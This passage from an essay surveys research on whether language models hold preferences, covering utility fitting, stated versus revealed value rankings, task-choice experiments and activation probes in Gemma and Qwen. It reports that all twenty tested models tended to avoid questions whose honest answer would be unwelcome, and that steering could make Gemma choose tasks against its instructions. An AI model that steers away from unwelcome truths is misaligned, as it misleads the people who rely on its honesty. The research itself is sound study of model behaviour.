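In another of their experiments, the models evaluated pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example with one more individualist and the other more collectivist. For three of the six cultural contrasts, the results differed significantly depending on whether the models compared the two letters or rated each separately. Like the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, this is evidence against the view that both kinds of answer reflect a single fixed value for each option. Asking the models to give reasons before answering also changed the results for three contrasts.

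Khan and colleagues then repeated one of the most striking tests from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country by a curve,

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair.

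A slight tendency in the answers can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is the same for both countries. Saving ten times as many lives adds a × ln 10, or about 2.3a, to the utility, so a rate of ten to one requires b to differ by 2.3a. If a were 0.1, the difference would be 0.23, and with the variances in the earlier example, the model would pick the Japanese life over the American one only 59 percent of the time.

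GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it values all lives equally, because it may have learned in training that "No preference" is the acceptable answer. Savage's test for indifference would help. If GPT-4o values lives equally, it should choose two American lives over one Japanese life even when it can answer "No preference", whereas the fitted exchange rate implies that it would choose the Japanese life. The experiment does show that utilities fitted to forced answers can fail to predict a model's answers when it doesn't have to choose.

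### What models say and what they choose

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, and researchers have looked for similar gaps in language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They asked each model which of two values it preferred, and separately asked it what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other.

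When the models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers discarded those answers, probably because this removed comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. So many answers were neutral that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

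Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it answered the dilemmas. For many models, including all those in the Claude family, choices matched the ranking less closely with the instruction than without it. This should not happen if the ranking described what guides the model's choices.

In these dilemmas, however, the model only says what it would do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also contrasts the principles that models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those decisions were hypothetical too, since the researchers only told the model, for example, that it controlled a runaway trolley. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the model had to begin the task it chose. They tested twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini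 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as converting temperatures, or creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, most models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them favoured questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. All twenty models tended to avoid questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86 percent of the time.

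Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. But if the options are shown in random order, a model that always picks the first one will have cycles in a quarter of all sets of three, whatever the options are. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest bias towards one position, the correlation for the questions was −0.60. The correlation for a set of professional tasks was only −0.25, and not statistically significant. They prefer to include the biased models because choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring how orderly a model's behaviour is, but to find out how it ranks the tasks, we should separate the bias from the ranking.

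Making a model do the task it has chosen is better than asking a hypothetical question, because it tests whether the model's answer is linked to its later behaviour. Economists make people play out their choices partly because people care about the prize. But a language model does a task by producing more text, and whether it has anything at stake is part of what we are trying to find out. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to motivate better performance, but found no reliable effect. The preferences are therefore better at predicting which tasks a model will choose than how it will respond to an incentive.

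### Reading a value before the comparison

A model that stored only comparisons, like the duelling bandit, could give all these answers. To find out whether a model evaluates each option on its own, researchers can show it a single option and examine its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes the text. If these predict whether the model will choose that option over others, the model has information about the option's value before it makes any comparison.

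Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to do this. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For larger models, the utilities they read from the activations for single outcomes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But a probe might succeed using only information about an outcome's topic. If a model usually prefers less poverty to more kayaks, that information is enough to predict many of its choices. Being able to read a value from the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it.

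Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues addressed both problems in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only one task. They then tested the probe on new tasks and on topics left out of its training.

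| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with fitted utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with fitted utilities, new topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Effect of changing the activations | Almost complete control of choices | No comparable effect |

To check whether the topic alone explained these results, they trained a similar probe on a separate network that represents only what a text is about, and it did worse. They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the first probe's score for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them. When Gemma was in its normal role as a helpful assistant, the first probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When they instructed Gemma to play an evil character, that probe scored the harmful tasks higher, but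 the probe on the separate network still scored the harmless tasks higher.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses this information by giving it prompts with two tasks and changing its activations. They added a pattern made from the probe's weights to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. The change was at most 6 percent of the activations' average size. As they varied it from strongest against a task to strongest in its favour, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1 percent to 99 percent. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

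This bears on the dispute more directly than consistent answers do, because it concerns what the model computes on the way to an answer. Changing both tasks at once doesn't separate the two views, since it would also change a state that represented only the difference between the tasks. Changing one task is more informative. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the pattern from one task's words could completely determine the choice, but adding it made little difference. The researchers suggest that most harmless tasks already have values near the top of the range. The asymmetry is easier to explain if each task has its own value, as the desire-first view implies.

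In the experiments on monkeys, each juice kept the same value when the alternative changed. Gilg and colleagues' main experiments don't show whether tasks do too. They trained the probe on prompts with one task but changed the model's choices in prompts with two, and the second task may affect how the model values the first. Even the value of a single task could be implicitly comparative. It could, for example, be a measure of how much better the task is than a typical request.

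Several independent patterns tracked the utilities, so the paper doesn't claim to have found the only one. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but changing the activations had no comparable effect in Qwen. Either Qwen's choices don't depend on this pattern or the method failed to change it in the right way. We therefore have good evidence that Gemma has an internal state that plays part of the role of utility, and weaker evidence that Qwen does.

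Even in Gemma, being able to read a pattern from the model's activations and change it doesn't show that the pattern is a desire. Language models usually favour "men and women" over "women and men". In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could read the strength of such word-order preferences from the activations and change it, but nobody would infer that a model wants men to come first. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses "preference" only for how a model divides probability among equally good answers, such as numbers. The pattern in Gemma is a better candidate for a desire because it applies to thousands of tasks, changes with instructions and affects what the model goes on to do.

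### Whose desires would they be?

Whether this is enough for desire depends on what desire is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question by looking for internal representations and dispositions to act. The experiments on Gemma provide some evidence of both, since the pattern carries information about a task and affects whether the model does it.

An interpretivist can start from behaviour alone. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider whether language models only pass on human writing, as a photocopier does, or have beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretivists, whom they call interpretationists, may hold that the models have such attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald stress that under interpretivism very simple creatures could have desires, and a system could have them without being conscious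 or intelligent.

If interpretivism is correct, a utility function that fits a model's forced answers is not enough to show what the model desires, because the best interpretation must also cover the rest of its behaviour. For GPT-4o, that includes choosing "No preference" for every pair of countries. An interpretation could also attribute desires to a model without settling whether it computes values for single options or only comparisons. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Meacham and Weisberg's bank machine raises the same worry, and an interpretivist who considers only a narrow range of behaviour has no good answer.

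Sceptics can say that a model's answers come from the prompt and not from any desire for the outcomes. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something. Someone who tells a researcher that she would rather have a kayak than a parrot also wants to answer the question, and her answer is evidence of that preference only if it is sincere. Developers train language models to produce answers that people approve of, so a model might be disposed to give suitable answers without also wanting a kayak.

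Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further, arguing in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that answers "A" has not stated a preference. This is a bigger problem for tests of stated preferences than for the experiments by Wang and colleagues, because we can observe which task a model performs without assuming that its words mean anything.

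Alternatively, the model may be playing a role. An actor who plays a coffee lover will order coffee on stage, even if she prefers tea, because she believes her character wants it. That belief is a cognitive state. The pattern in Gemma might likewise represent how much a helpful assistant, or an evil one, would like a task. Changing the pattern would then change the model's choices for the same reason that a different script would change the actor's.

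*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a test that would help identify desires. Researchers would list the functions that common sense assigns to beliefs, desires and intentions, and count an internal state as a desire only if it has the functions of a desire and not those of the other two. However, the paper also raises doubts about whether researchers can do this with current tools, even in paradigm cases.

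Gilg and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of the role-playing explanation. The pattern they found for the helpful assistant also controlled Gemma's choices when it played six other characters, and it could make the model choose a task that went against its instructions. But the probe was much worse at predicting the evil character's choices, with a correlation of only 0.24. In Qwen, a probe for the assistant barely predicted the choices of a version retrained to be sadistic, and a probe for the sadistic version barely predicted the assistant's. So if these states are desires, they may belong to the character rather than to the network. One network could then support several conflicting sets of desires, and a utility function fitted to its answers would describe only the character that answered.
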